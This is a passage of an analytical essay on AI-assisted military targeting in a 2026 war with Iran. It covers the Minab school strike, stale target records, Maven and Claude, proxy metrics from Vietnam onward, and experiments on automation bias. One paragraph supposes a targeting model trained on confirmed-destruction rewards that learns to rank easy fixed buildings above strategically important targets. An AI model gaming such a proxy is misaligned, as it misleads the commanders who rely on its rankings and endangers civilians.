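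The fullest account so far is Bloomberg's September investigation, which drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that those officials said flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. The headline goes further than the finding, in which overreliance on AI was one of several factors. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), an article for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, also lists old data, old images and Maven.

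That finding seems to conflict with the officials' statements in March, but they may both be true. Software that passes on a wrong label unchanged can still contribute to a death if officers rely on it too much, checking less carefully because they assume it would have flagged any problem. All these accounts depend on anonymous officials, some of whom may be protecting a programme, a budget or a commander, so their agreement that the data were old deserves more trust than their views on whose fault that was.

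### What is known about the software's part

During the campaign, Maven included the language model Claude. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Neither account establishes that any software proposed the school as a target. Software probably wasn't needed to find it, because the site was most likely already on a list of fixed targets, and Albergotti's sources said the military's AI was mostly designed to find unknown or moving ones.

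Just Security suggests, more plausibly, that Maven or a similar tool may have taken in the DIA's old target codes without verifying them. If so, the software didn't create the error but may have given it a "false aura of analytical confidence". A planner could then see a ten-year-old label beside coordinates, weapon options and timings computed that morning, and the label would look just as current. This is conjecture about how the tool handled one entry, and the public evidence neither confirms nor refutes it.

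The published accounts also do not establish whether Maven ranked the building, whether its users saw the age alerts, whether anyone compared old and new images, or exactly who approved the target. The Pentagon's inquiry could presumably answer most of these questions. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and Central Command kept it. AP (2026) reported in early July that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings. The review was still unreleased in September, according to Bloomberg's investigation that month.

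Cohen also reported that the third stage of damage assessment, in which the DIA normally reviews all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. Analysts had completed the first two stages within a week of the strike, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. His sources said that Central Command also restricted access to the inquiry's interviews, although commanders still striking Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that the inquiry replaced the third stage, and that the delay reflected failures going back years and involving several layers.

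Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave Congress another reason for the delay. The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* reported that he called the inquiry "complex" because, he said, the school sat on an active cruise missile site. The school's fence and separate entrances are reasons not to treat it as part of the base. Even if there were missiles next door, they would not have made the classrooms a military target, though planners attacking the missiles would have had to weigh the danger to the children. The UN human rights chief and several UN experts have called for an independent investigation.

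### Absent, old and unconnected records

At Minab the correction already existed in a tool that the targeting database couldn't access, so connecting the two might have been enough. If no American had ever noticed the school, the database would have needed new intelligence. If the only problem had been an old entry, somebody would have had to look again. In all three cases, the screen would show the same words, "naval facility", and a confidence figure calculated from that label would be the same too.

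Software can warn users that an entry is old, because the entry includes a date, but it will miss a note stored in a system it can't access. A search that finds no sign of a school is therefore hard to interpret unless the user knows which databases the software searched.

The effect of age can be estimated. Suppose an entry has a probability *q* of being correct when an analyst makes it, and in each later year there is a chance *h* that the building changes its use for good. After *t* years, the probability that the entry is still correct is:

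*q*(1 − *h*)^*t*

The next table uses imaginary figures, starting from an entry that is 98 per cent certain.

| Buildings that change use each year | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 98 per cent | 96 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 97 per cent | 93 per cent | 89 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 95 per cent | 84 per cent | 72 per cent |

Suppose a strike again requires a probability of at least 90 per cent. If 1 per cent of buildings change each year, the probability for an entry falls below that level after about eight and a half years. If 3 per cent change, it falls below that level in less than three years. The Minab entry appears to have described the site as it was before the fence was built, which would make the entry at least about ten years old. For a building that might hold 200 children, the required probability would be far higher,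 and an entry of almost any age would need to be checked again.

A database that stores only the label keeps the original 98 per cent for ever. To lower the figure over time, the staff would need a realistic value of *h*, which they could estimate by re-checking a random sample of old entries and counting how many had changed. The rate would differ by type of site. A missile silo is unlikely to change use, but people may well reuse an ordinary building at the edge of a base, next to a growing town.

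### Using AI to check the list

By September, Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some targeting experts had hoped for something similar. The Decoder describes one idea, which is to automatically compare the target list with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review.

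Such a check is worth making because it can be useful even with modest accuracy. Suppose a list contains 2,000 fixed targets, of which 40 have since become civilian buildings. Software compares old and new images, and flags 90 per cent of the changed buildings and 10 per cent of the others. It finds 36 of the 40 but also flags 196 buildings that are still military, so only 16 per cent of its 232 flags are right. That precision would be appalling in a list of people to attack, but here a wrong flag only leads an analyst to re-check an entry unnecessarily. If each re-check took perhaps two hours, 12 analysts could get through all 232 in a week.

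Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab error because an internet search or a closer look at the images could have prevented it. This argument relies partly on hindsight, since journalists searching for a school in Minab knew what they were looking for and where. A search across a whole target list would turn up many schools near bases and many misplaced map pins. No published test shows how well the tools available in February would have performed.

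An enemy could also exploit the check. If an online listing were enough to remove a building from the target list, Iran could protect a command post by registering it as a school and painting a football pitch in the yard. A listing should therefore prompt a closer look, not automatic removal. Pictures of children arriving every morning for weeks would be much harder to fake.

More software also won't help if nobody has time to deal with what it finds. Without those 12 analysts, the 232 flags would be more warnings for a hurried commander to dismiss. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the project behind Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely fill the posts.

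People who want to restrict targeting aids can cite the same case. Albergotti defends AI's record at Minab but warns that automation allows more strikes and could repeat deadly errors at scale. Suppose software lets a staff prepare twice as many targets from the same database. If the share of outdated entries stays the same and nobody adds checks, the number of wrong strikes doubles, even though the software introduces no errors.

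The Minab strike is therefore a better argument for software that looks for reasons to remove targets than for software that adds them. Software that flags targets for removal still needs a rule to back it up, such as blocking any flagged target until a named person has checked a recent image and recorded the result. If CNN's sources are right, the platform used before the strike already produced the warning, but commanders were able to approve the targets anyway.

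## Counting strikes in place of measuring success

Even if every entry on a target list were correct, a commander would still need to know whether striking those targets was helping to win the war. Photographs can't show this, so staffs instead report proxy measures, quantities that are easier to count, such as sorties flown, targets struck and enemy soldiers killed.

Some proxies have little to do with the aim from the start. Others follow it quite well until someone rewards people for raising the number, and they find ways to do so without getting closer to the aim. Social scientists call this second problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

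Both faults affected South Vietnam's coastal patrols in 1964, according to *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the Vietnam War. American advisers began to judge the patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons each month. The patrols went where boats were crowded together, although they were more likely to find insurgents elsewhere. As a hypothetical example, suppose a crew could search 300 boats a month in a busy bay, where one in 1,000 carries weapons, or 60 on a remote coast, where one in 50 does. Moving from the coast to the bay would multiply the crew's searches by five but cut its expected finds from 1.2 a month to 0.3.

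### The body count

The best-known military proxy for success is the body count, the number of enemy dead that American units reported in Vietnam. The US command had no front line to track, and Washington did not let it launch large ground invasions of North Vietnam or Laos. The command hoped instead to kill communist soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, so it needed to know how many had died.

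Units counted bodies after a fight and reported the number up the chain of command. For every 100 known dead, headquarters added 28, raised to 35 by 1967, to account for wounded soldiers who would die later or never fight again.

A low body count could keep an officer from being promoted. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam, recalled that after a battle people would radio him for a number and tell him to make one up if he had none. Eventually he would say something like 250 to get rid of them. Other officers counted dead civilians as enemy troops.

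Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later sent a 60-question survey to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, according to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. Nearly two-thirds of the generals called the body count "often inflated", and one wrote that many commanders filed false reports to avoid losing their posts, according to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*. Gallitelli notes that only 2 per cent thought the count was an effective measure of success.

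A second measure sometimes exposed the problem. *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017) reports that in Operation Speedy Express, one American division reported 10,899 enemy dead but found only 748 weapons, or about one for every 15 bodies. The Army promoted the division's commander even though the ratio suggests that many of the dead were unarmed civilians. Retreating fighters may also have carried off some weapons.

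The total for the whole war may have been about right. Askonas puts the error at no more than 15 or 20 per cent. *The War in Numbers* also argues that the total was probably not much too high, because many communist soldiers died of disease or under bombs and shells where nobody could count them. These deaths roughly balanced the invented ones. But a commander can't use a total that is right only because errors cancel out to judge which units or tactics are working.

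Accurate counting wouldn't have saved the strategy either. The communists limited their losses by choosing when to fight, and they accepted far more deaths than the Americans had expected. The Americans also needed to know how many enemy soldiers remained, and their headquarters distorted that number too. It put the guerrillas and militia at 112,760 in May 1966 and repeated that figure until October 1967. When analysts found that the true total for all categories was probably well over 400,000, senior officers feared the press's reaction and dropped the militias and political workers from the count. The official total fell from 295,840 in September 1967 to 235,852 in October.

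The error in the count of North Vietnam's regular troops was just as serious. When the communists launched the Tet Offensive at the end of January 1968, the American list showed 55,744 of them in the South. By July, headquarters admitted that there had been 93,501.

Commanders still needed some measure, because without numbers they would have had to rely on officers' impressions, which ambition can distort just as easily. Askonas also notes that much of the war was against large regular units, for which enemy losses were relevant, and that the body count was one of more than 180 measures headquarters used. In his view, the count would have remained valuable if headquarters could have collected it in total secrecy. But the careers of the officers who supplied the numbers depended on what they reported.

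This defence of counting holds only if someone without a stake in the result does the counting. The 180 measures didn't help much, because the command had no strategy that made clear which of them mattered. Gallitelli retells an old joke in which Pentagon officials in 1967 give a computer all their figures on ships, guns and ammunition and ask when they will win in Vietnam, and it answers that they won in 1965.

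### Turning hamlets into scores

The US mission introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System in January 1967. It measured whether the South Vietnamese government controlled the countryside, which was closer to the war's aim. Each month, the American adviser in every district rated every hamlet on military, political, economic and social criteria. Provincial staff reviewed the reports, and computers in Saigon compiled them.

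In an A hamlet, the government worked well and had practically eliminated the insurgents. B and C hamlets were reasonably secure. Insurgents had a strong presence at night in D hamlets and dominated E hamlets after dark. The last category, VC, stood for Viet Cong, the American name for the insurgents, and meant that they were in full control. The counts in *The War in Numbers* give these shares of all rated hamlets:

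| Date | A | A, B or C | VC |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 1 per cent | 40 per cent | 33 per cent |
| January 1968 | 2 per cent | 45 per cent | 32 per cent |
| May 1968 | 2 per cent | 40 per cent | 35 per cent |
| January 1969 | 2 per cent | 60 per cent | 25 per cent |
| January 1970 | 4 per cent | 81 per cent | 5 per cent |

The ratings could reflect setbacks, since they fell after the Tet Offensive. But the middle column includes both hamlets with a thin government presence and hamlets with a clinic, a school and no insurgents. Under a policy called "fast-and-thin" pacification, the government prioritized superficial control of many hamlets over firmer control of fewer. That explains how the figures in the middle column could double in three years while hardly any hamlets reached A.

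Missing ratings could also inflate the result. In January 1969 another 1,668 hamlets had no proper rating. If all of them were insecure, the share of hamlets in the three best categories was 53 per cent rather than 60.

Sources disagree about whether advisers inflated the scores. *The War in Numbers* argues that American and Vietnamese officers often inflated them to help their careers. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968), in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, found no evidence of this. Working under an Army contract, they visited advisory teams in 40 districts, sent Saigon students to interview villagers, and compared the advisers' ratings with those of residents, hamlet chiefs and analysts. The security ratings were reasonably reliable, but the result for economic and social development was less clear.

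Pool and colleagues explained that they could test only whether observers agreed, because nobody had a true measure of control to check their accuracy against. Their fieldwork began in August 1967, when the system was seven months old, so it can't rule out inflation in later years. They recommended that the Army judge advisers on candour and accuracy instead of progress, which would have removed much of the motive to inflate.

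### Predicting the effects of a strike

Effects-based operations began partly as an alternative to counting destroyed targets. When US Air Force officers such as John Warden and David Deptula planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, they asked what each strike should change. For example, cutting off an air-defence network's electricity for a few hours may be enough to disable it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Firing for Effects* dates the approach to the first night of that war. On the first day, the Coalition flew about 1,300 offensive sorties against 152 targets.

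A decade later the ambitions were much larger. DAML's *Effects Based Operations and Operational Net Assessment* (2002), a briefing from a Pentagon research programme, defines effects-based operations as a process for obtaining a desired strategic outcome by military and non-military means. It assumes that as a force learns more about the enemy, it can produce the effects it wants with less risk of unintended ones.

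For the bus depot that may be repairing launcher trucks, this means predicting a chain of four links. The bombs wreck the workshop, the launchers go out of service, the enemy's commanders stop contesting the coast, and their government makes concessions. If each link has an 80 per cent chance of holding and the links are independent, the chance that all four hold is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

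So a plan will probably fail even if each step is likely to work. For the whole plan to have an 80 per cent chance of success, each step would need about a 95 per cent chance.

Real links may not be independent, because an enemy close to collapse may give way at every step and a determined one may hold out at every step. The whole chain would have an 80 per cent chance of holding if the links always held or failed together, but only a 20 per cent chance if no two links ever failed together.

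Extra strikes mainly help with the early links. By bombing enough workshops, a force might make it almost certain that the launchers stop working. But the enemy has only one government, and destroying another workshop doesn't give the force another independent chance of getting the decision it wants. If the first two links are certain and the other two stay at 80 per cent, the whole chain has a 64 per cent chance of success, and striking more workshops can't raise it.

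In 2008 General James Mattis, the head of US Joint Forces Command, which helped to develop doctrine for all the services, rejected effects-based operations. He argued in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* that the enemy's free will makes most of war unpredictable, much as Clausewitz had. He also argued that the approach required unattainable knowledge of the enemy, led headquarters to demand ever more information, encouraged them to micromanage officers in the field, and confused people with its vocabulary.

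Mattis's main example was Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah in Lebanon. Some Israeli officers had come to believe that precise air attacks on critical systems could immobilise the enemy with few or no ground troops. He blamed Israel's poor performance partly on this belief, and ordered his own command to stop using the terms immediately.

But he accepted that such analysis is useful against "closed systems" such as power grids, roads and railways, where staff can measure the effects, and this exception matters for targeting aids. Even a power grid isn't entirely closed, because engineers repair it and headquarters switch to generators. Still, an analyst can trace which substation supplies which radar, but can't trace in the same way what a government's willingness to fight depends on.

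Air-power advocates replied that Mattis was attacking a distortion of their idea. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) argues that the original principles did not require perfect intelligence or restrict initiative on the battlefield. Some Air Force officers blamed Joint Forces Command for tying a sensible way of planning to oversold computer models. Others thought the approach could have helped in Iraq in 2003. They argued that planners who started from the desired outcome would have had to consider what it required after the main fighting ended, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It*. The Air Force later reaffirmed an "effects-based approach" in its doctrine, according to the magazine's *The Assault on EBO*.

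The advocates have the better argument for planning this way, because every order to bomb something assumes an effect, and a staff that writes the assumption down can check it later. Mattis is more persuasive about prediction, and the more careful advocates had already conceded that nobody can predict effects with certainty. A planner can still use the chain as a list of assumptions. If the launchers are out of service after a week but the enemy is fighting as hard as before, the plan has failed at the third link, and hitting more workshops won't fix it.

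### Strikes and results in the war with Iran

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is over six times the number for the first day of the 1991 Gulf War, though the comparison is rough because planners can list an air base as one target or a dozen. Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, reported 5,500 American strikes in the first 11 days. O'Connor writes that the total reached 13,000 within a month, but the White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives 38 days.

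Progress towards the war's aims was much harder to see. In June, with a preliminary peace deal in place, Sullivan (2026) recalled in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* that President Trump's goals had ranged from destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities to ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon. Turse (2026) judged in the same month, in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. By mid-July, American forces were bombing Iran at the heaviest rate since the start of the war, according to McIntyre (2026) in *US is bombing Iran at the heaviest rate since start of the war*.

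In July, Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. O'Connor describes this as the list of targets in Iran, but Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), which summarises the original report by the news site Axios, shows that it belonged to a two-week campaign against Iran's ability to attack ships around the Strait of Hormuz. Talks led by Oman and a shortage of interceptor missiles also influenced Trump's decision to stop the strikes.

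Cooper does not seem to have mistaken the number of strikes for success, at least by then. He thought that the campaign had greatly weakened Iran's ability to attack shipping, but that further strikes short of full-scale war would serve no strategic purpose, according to Anadolu Agency's *CENTCOM Komutanı Cooper'ın, "hedefler tükendiği" için Hürmüz saldırılarının bitmesini istediği iddiası* (2026).

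The war was still unresolved on 26 November. O'Connor wrote that Iran was attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers still using the strait, which was effectively under blockade. Cooper may still have been right about the damage. If shipowners stay away whenever there is a serious risk of a hit, a force could destroy nine in ten launchers and bring back hardly any tankers. The count of destroyed launchers would be accurate, but a commander could learn little from it about whether the strait was open.

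The killing of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day shows even more clearly that a completely successful strike may not achieve its wider purpose. Khamenei's son replaced him, and Iran kept fighting.

### Was the software at fault?

In *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (2026), Steven Feldstein called the war unique in the scale of both its asymmetric fighting and its use of AI. Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, later told O'Connor that armed forces use targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He said the systems don't address whether faster and larger campaigns lead to victory, and that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". He thinks this focus on output damaged the chances of a meaningful victory.

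Officials celebrated speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy in January, Cooper praised AI in March for helping leaders decide faster than the enemy could react, and the administration repeatedly declared victory. These statements fit Feldstein's argument, but they don't establish that anyone started or prolonged the war because targets had become easy to produce. Establishing that would require records of the leaders' deliberations.

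Several critics think the strategy would have failed anyway. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that Iran was fighting for its existence while the United States was not, and that every earlier American attempt to win a war by bombing alone had failed. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, sees another failure of strategic air power, this time with AI assistance. Marcus, in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, reports a diplomat's view that the United States underestimated Iran's resilience and didn't anticipate its countermoves. Marcus calls the piece a "hot take", and it offers little direct evidence of what officials asked the software to do.

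Bombing has a generally poor record of achieving political aims. A possible exception is Kosovo, where Yugoslavia withdrew its forces in 1999 after 78 days of NATO bombing and no ground invasion, although historians disagree about how far the bombing was responsible. Leaders confused output with success long before targeting aids existed. The United States failed to save South Vietnam even though, by the count in *The War in Numbers*, American aircraft dropped about 6.7 million tons of munitions on Indochina, more than twice what the United States and Britain together dropped in Europe during the Second World War.

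The strategy was therefore probably the main fault. With slower planning, the staff might have struck 300 targets on the first day instead of 1,000, but that would hardly have made Iran's government more likely to give in.

The software may still have been partly at fault. Former officials told O'Connor that it largely did what its programmers intended, but one of its tasks involved a judgement about strategy. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude, ranked targets by importance. The public accounts don't specify whether this meant importance to Iran's armed forces or to the political result Trump wanted, and a target that matters a great deal to one may hardly matter to the other.

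Developers can also build a proxy for success into the software during training. If they reward a model each time analysts confirm that a strike destroyed its target, the model will learn to favour large, fixed buildings, which are easy to hit and photograph. It may then rank an empty barracks above a mobile workshop that keeps launchers running. No published evidence shows that anyone trained Maven this way, but a buyer would need to ask what the developers rewarded.

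Slow planning also had an accidental benefit, because a staff that can prepare only 100 targets a week has to argue about which 100 matter. If software produces ten times as many, the staff can skip the argument and keep striking until the list runs out. Targeting aids could therefore prolong a strategy that isn't working, although nobody has tested this by comparing campaigns with and without them.

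Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. In the Strait of Hormuz, a military staff could start checking by counting the tankers that pass each week. The count would still be a proxy for success, since Iran could let ships through for a month and then close the strait again. But shipowners decide whether to send a tanker, so an officer couldn't raise the count by choosing easier targets.

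## Whether operators trust these tools too much or too little

A person reviewing a recommended target can err by approving a wrong recommendation or rejecting a correct one. Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. It can lead someone to act on wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission, or to fail to act because no alert appeared, an error of omission. Officers preparing the Minab strike would have made an error of omission if they relied on Maven to flag any problem. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting an algorithm's advice more than its reliability warrants.

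Both definitions depend on how reliable the system is, so a single decision can't reveal either fault. An officer who follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes approve a wrong target without being biased, and ignoring a system that is usually wrong is sensible. Researchers often call trust calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability in the kind of case at hand.

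Suppose a share *p* of the software's recommendations are right. A reviewer rejects a share *x* of the wrong ones and a share *y* of the right ones. The review raises the number of correct decisions only if:

(1 − *p*)*x* > *py*

If 90 per cent of a tool's recommendations are correct (*p* = 0.9) and both kinds of error count equally, review reduces errors only when the share of false targets rejected (*x*) is more than nine times the share of real targets rejected (*y*). A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the false targets would still add errors overall by rejecting more than about 7 per cent of the real ones. But if hitting a wrong target is nine times as bad as hitting a real one is good, review is worthwhile whenever *x* is greater than *y*. A degree of suspicion that would be excessive for a spam filter can therefore be right for air strikes. The reviewer still has to tell false targets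 from real ones better than chance, because rejecting three recommendations in ten at random would only break even under this weighting.

### An airliner and two friendly jets

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do. They write that Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

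The official inquiry contradicts them. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the sensor data were accurate but that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", a task left to the crew.

The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. When an operator on the Vincennes sent an electronic identification request, the equipment showed one reply in a military mode, with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had set the equipment to receive replies from the distance of the airfield, and this setting did not change as the airliner flew away, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on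 the ground. It never appeared again, but the crew had already labelled the airliner an F-14.

A petty officer then began to report that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although his own display showed it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed these reports on without checking the display in front of him. He later explained that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, not to data.

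The decision to fire came seven minutes and five seconds after the first detection. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time and had less than a minute to make the final decision. Two medical specialists who assisted the inquiry suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening misperceives whatever doesn't fit. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* quotes the investigating admiral, who similarly concluded that "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

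Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, then head of Central Command, thought the last one may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that a correct report would have saved the airliner, because the captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft heading for the ship and not answering warnings.

The American military was investigating itself, and Crowe put most of the blame on Iran, so his judgement of the captain calls for some caution. But the finding about altitude comes from the ship's data recordings, which contradicted what the crew remembered. The crew relied too much on one electronic reading, the single military reply, and too little on another, the altitude. "Algorithm aversion" describes this accident poorly, since nobody considered a machine's conclusion and rejected it.

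The Patriot accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq are closer to automation bias. Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the accidents partly to failures in the system's automatic tracking and its equipment for telling friend from foe. They add that established practice favoured the automated settings, so the errors went uncorrected. Because they describe a cascade of human and machine failures, blaming a few gullible operators would be misleading. A crew that leaves the system on automatic because the army taught it to is following a policy, which retraining one operator would not change.

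Operators need to know which of a system's outputs are dependable. Advice to trust machines more would have helped only the Vincennes crew, and advice to trust them less would have helped only the Patriot crews. The Vincennes's system measured the airliner's altitude directly and got it right, whereas the Patriot systems had to infer what kind of object was approaching and got it wrong.

### What people do with advice in experiments

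Accidents show that operators can cause deaths by trusting these tools too much or too little. Accidents can't show how common either error is, because nobody investigates the thousands of decisions that went well. Experiments can measure how often each error occurs, but only in the situations that researchers set up.

The largest study is Horowitz and Kahn's, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively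 tested and others as still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. They gave each person a single score for knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. After receiving AI advice, people with the lowest scores changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with middle scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest.

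This supports the prediction, but the differences are modest and few participants were at the top of the range. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The figure for changed answers also includes people who corrected a mistake, so it doesn't measure automation bias alone. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so it was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two answers. Participants would have done no worse by ignoring it, but they had no way of knowing that.

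In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the AI's advice by looking carefully, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages also count trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

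Either way, the cadets made this error less than half as often. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education may be responsible, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task before anyone advised them, getting 77 per cent right in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. They also took part three years later, after chatbots had become common, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The adjustments account for some of these differences, but can't separate the effect of West Point's teaching from the effect of whom it admits.

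The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially when expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information removed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study.

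The result counts against the common assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a computer. But comparing responses to human and machine advice can't show whether people trusted either one too much. Suppose 80 per cent of recommendations from each source are right, and reviewers approve 95 per cent of the human ones and 90 per cent of the machine's. The reviewers would seem averse to the algorithm, yet they would still be approving at least half of its wrong recommendations. If the human officers were instead more reliable than the machine, preferring their advice would be reasonable.

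*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment in Australia on snap decisions to shoot. Each of 81 officer cadets watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, playing the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. They had to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels like those of image-recognition software, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly.

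In one scene, a stranger approached the cadets' patrol with either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, which converts a score into a probability, they imply that the cadets decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when he had a rifle but only about 29 per cent when he had a camera. In the other camera cases, they shot at him. Software that correctly labelled the camera could in principle have prevented many of these errors.

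Dobos and colleagues point out that they had warned the cadets the labels might be wrong, and people may also prefer to trust their own eyes. The experiment was also small, and its margin of error does not rule out that correct labels could raise a 50 per cent chance of the right decision to about 60 per cent. The finding may not apply to a system like Lavender, because a gunner can see whether someone has a rifle but not whether they belong to an armed group. A reviewer who can't check the evidence directly has less reason to overrule the software.

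Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, measured trust by survey instead of observation. In October 2023, he asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where many future US generals and admirals study, to rate nine hypothetical uses of AI in a large war. These varied in features such as precision, human control and civilian deaths. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for moderately precise systems and 0.70 for the most precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Trust fell to 0.47 in the scenarios with the most civilian deaths.

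Lushenko concludes that officers do not defer to machines uncritically. Their ratings did differ between systems when they were told how precise each one was and what it would do. In a war they would seldom have figures for precision, and officers who answer a questionnaire cautiously may not decide cautiously when they are tired. One officer who wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," might still approve a long list of targets without checking each one.

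### What the cadets' 44 per cent means

Besides automation bias, Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. They conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them less averse to algorithms. If this were right, officers ignoring good software would be a greater danger to armed forces than officers following bad software.

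However, the figure appears to include people who agreed with the AI from the start. The study defines aversion as not switching to the AI's answer when the AI is right, but someone who has already given the right answer has nothing to switch to. Kahn and colleagues say they looked for cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials doesn't fit that description. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 easier trials should have included such advice, and the study counts 516. Random advice on a question with two answers contradicts the first answer about half the time, so excluding cases of agreement would have left around 260.

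The next table estimates how the 516 trials may have divided. It assumes that the advice was right in half of them, that cadets' first answers were right as often as during practice, and that no cadet changed an answer that agreed with the AI.

| AI's advice | Cadet's first answer | Trials | Switched to the AI's answer | Kept first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 199 | – | 199 |
| Right | Wrong | 59 | 29 | 30 |
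| Wrong | Right | 199 | 20 | 179 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 59 | – | 59 |

On these assumptions, the cadet agreed with the AI in 199 of the 229 cases of "aversion" and kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in the other 30. The cadets would then have accepted about half of the corrections they needed and rejected nine in ten of the wrong ones, which is a good record given that the advice was no better than a guess. They may have been less accurate under time pressure than in practice, which would change the split, but the measure would still count agreement with the AI as aversion.

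That problem also explains why the cadets and civilians have almost the same score. Anyone who never changes an answer will show "aversion" in the half of trials where the AI is right, whatever they think of AI. The score therefore starts at 50 per cent and falls slightly with each correction that people accept. The score can't support the conclusion that aversion is more common than automation bias.

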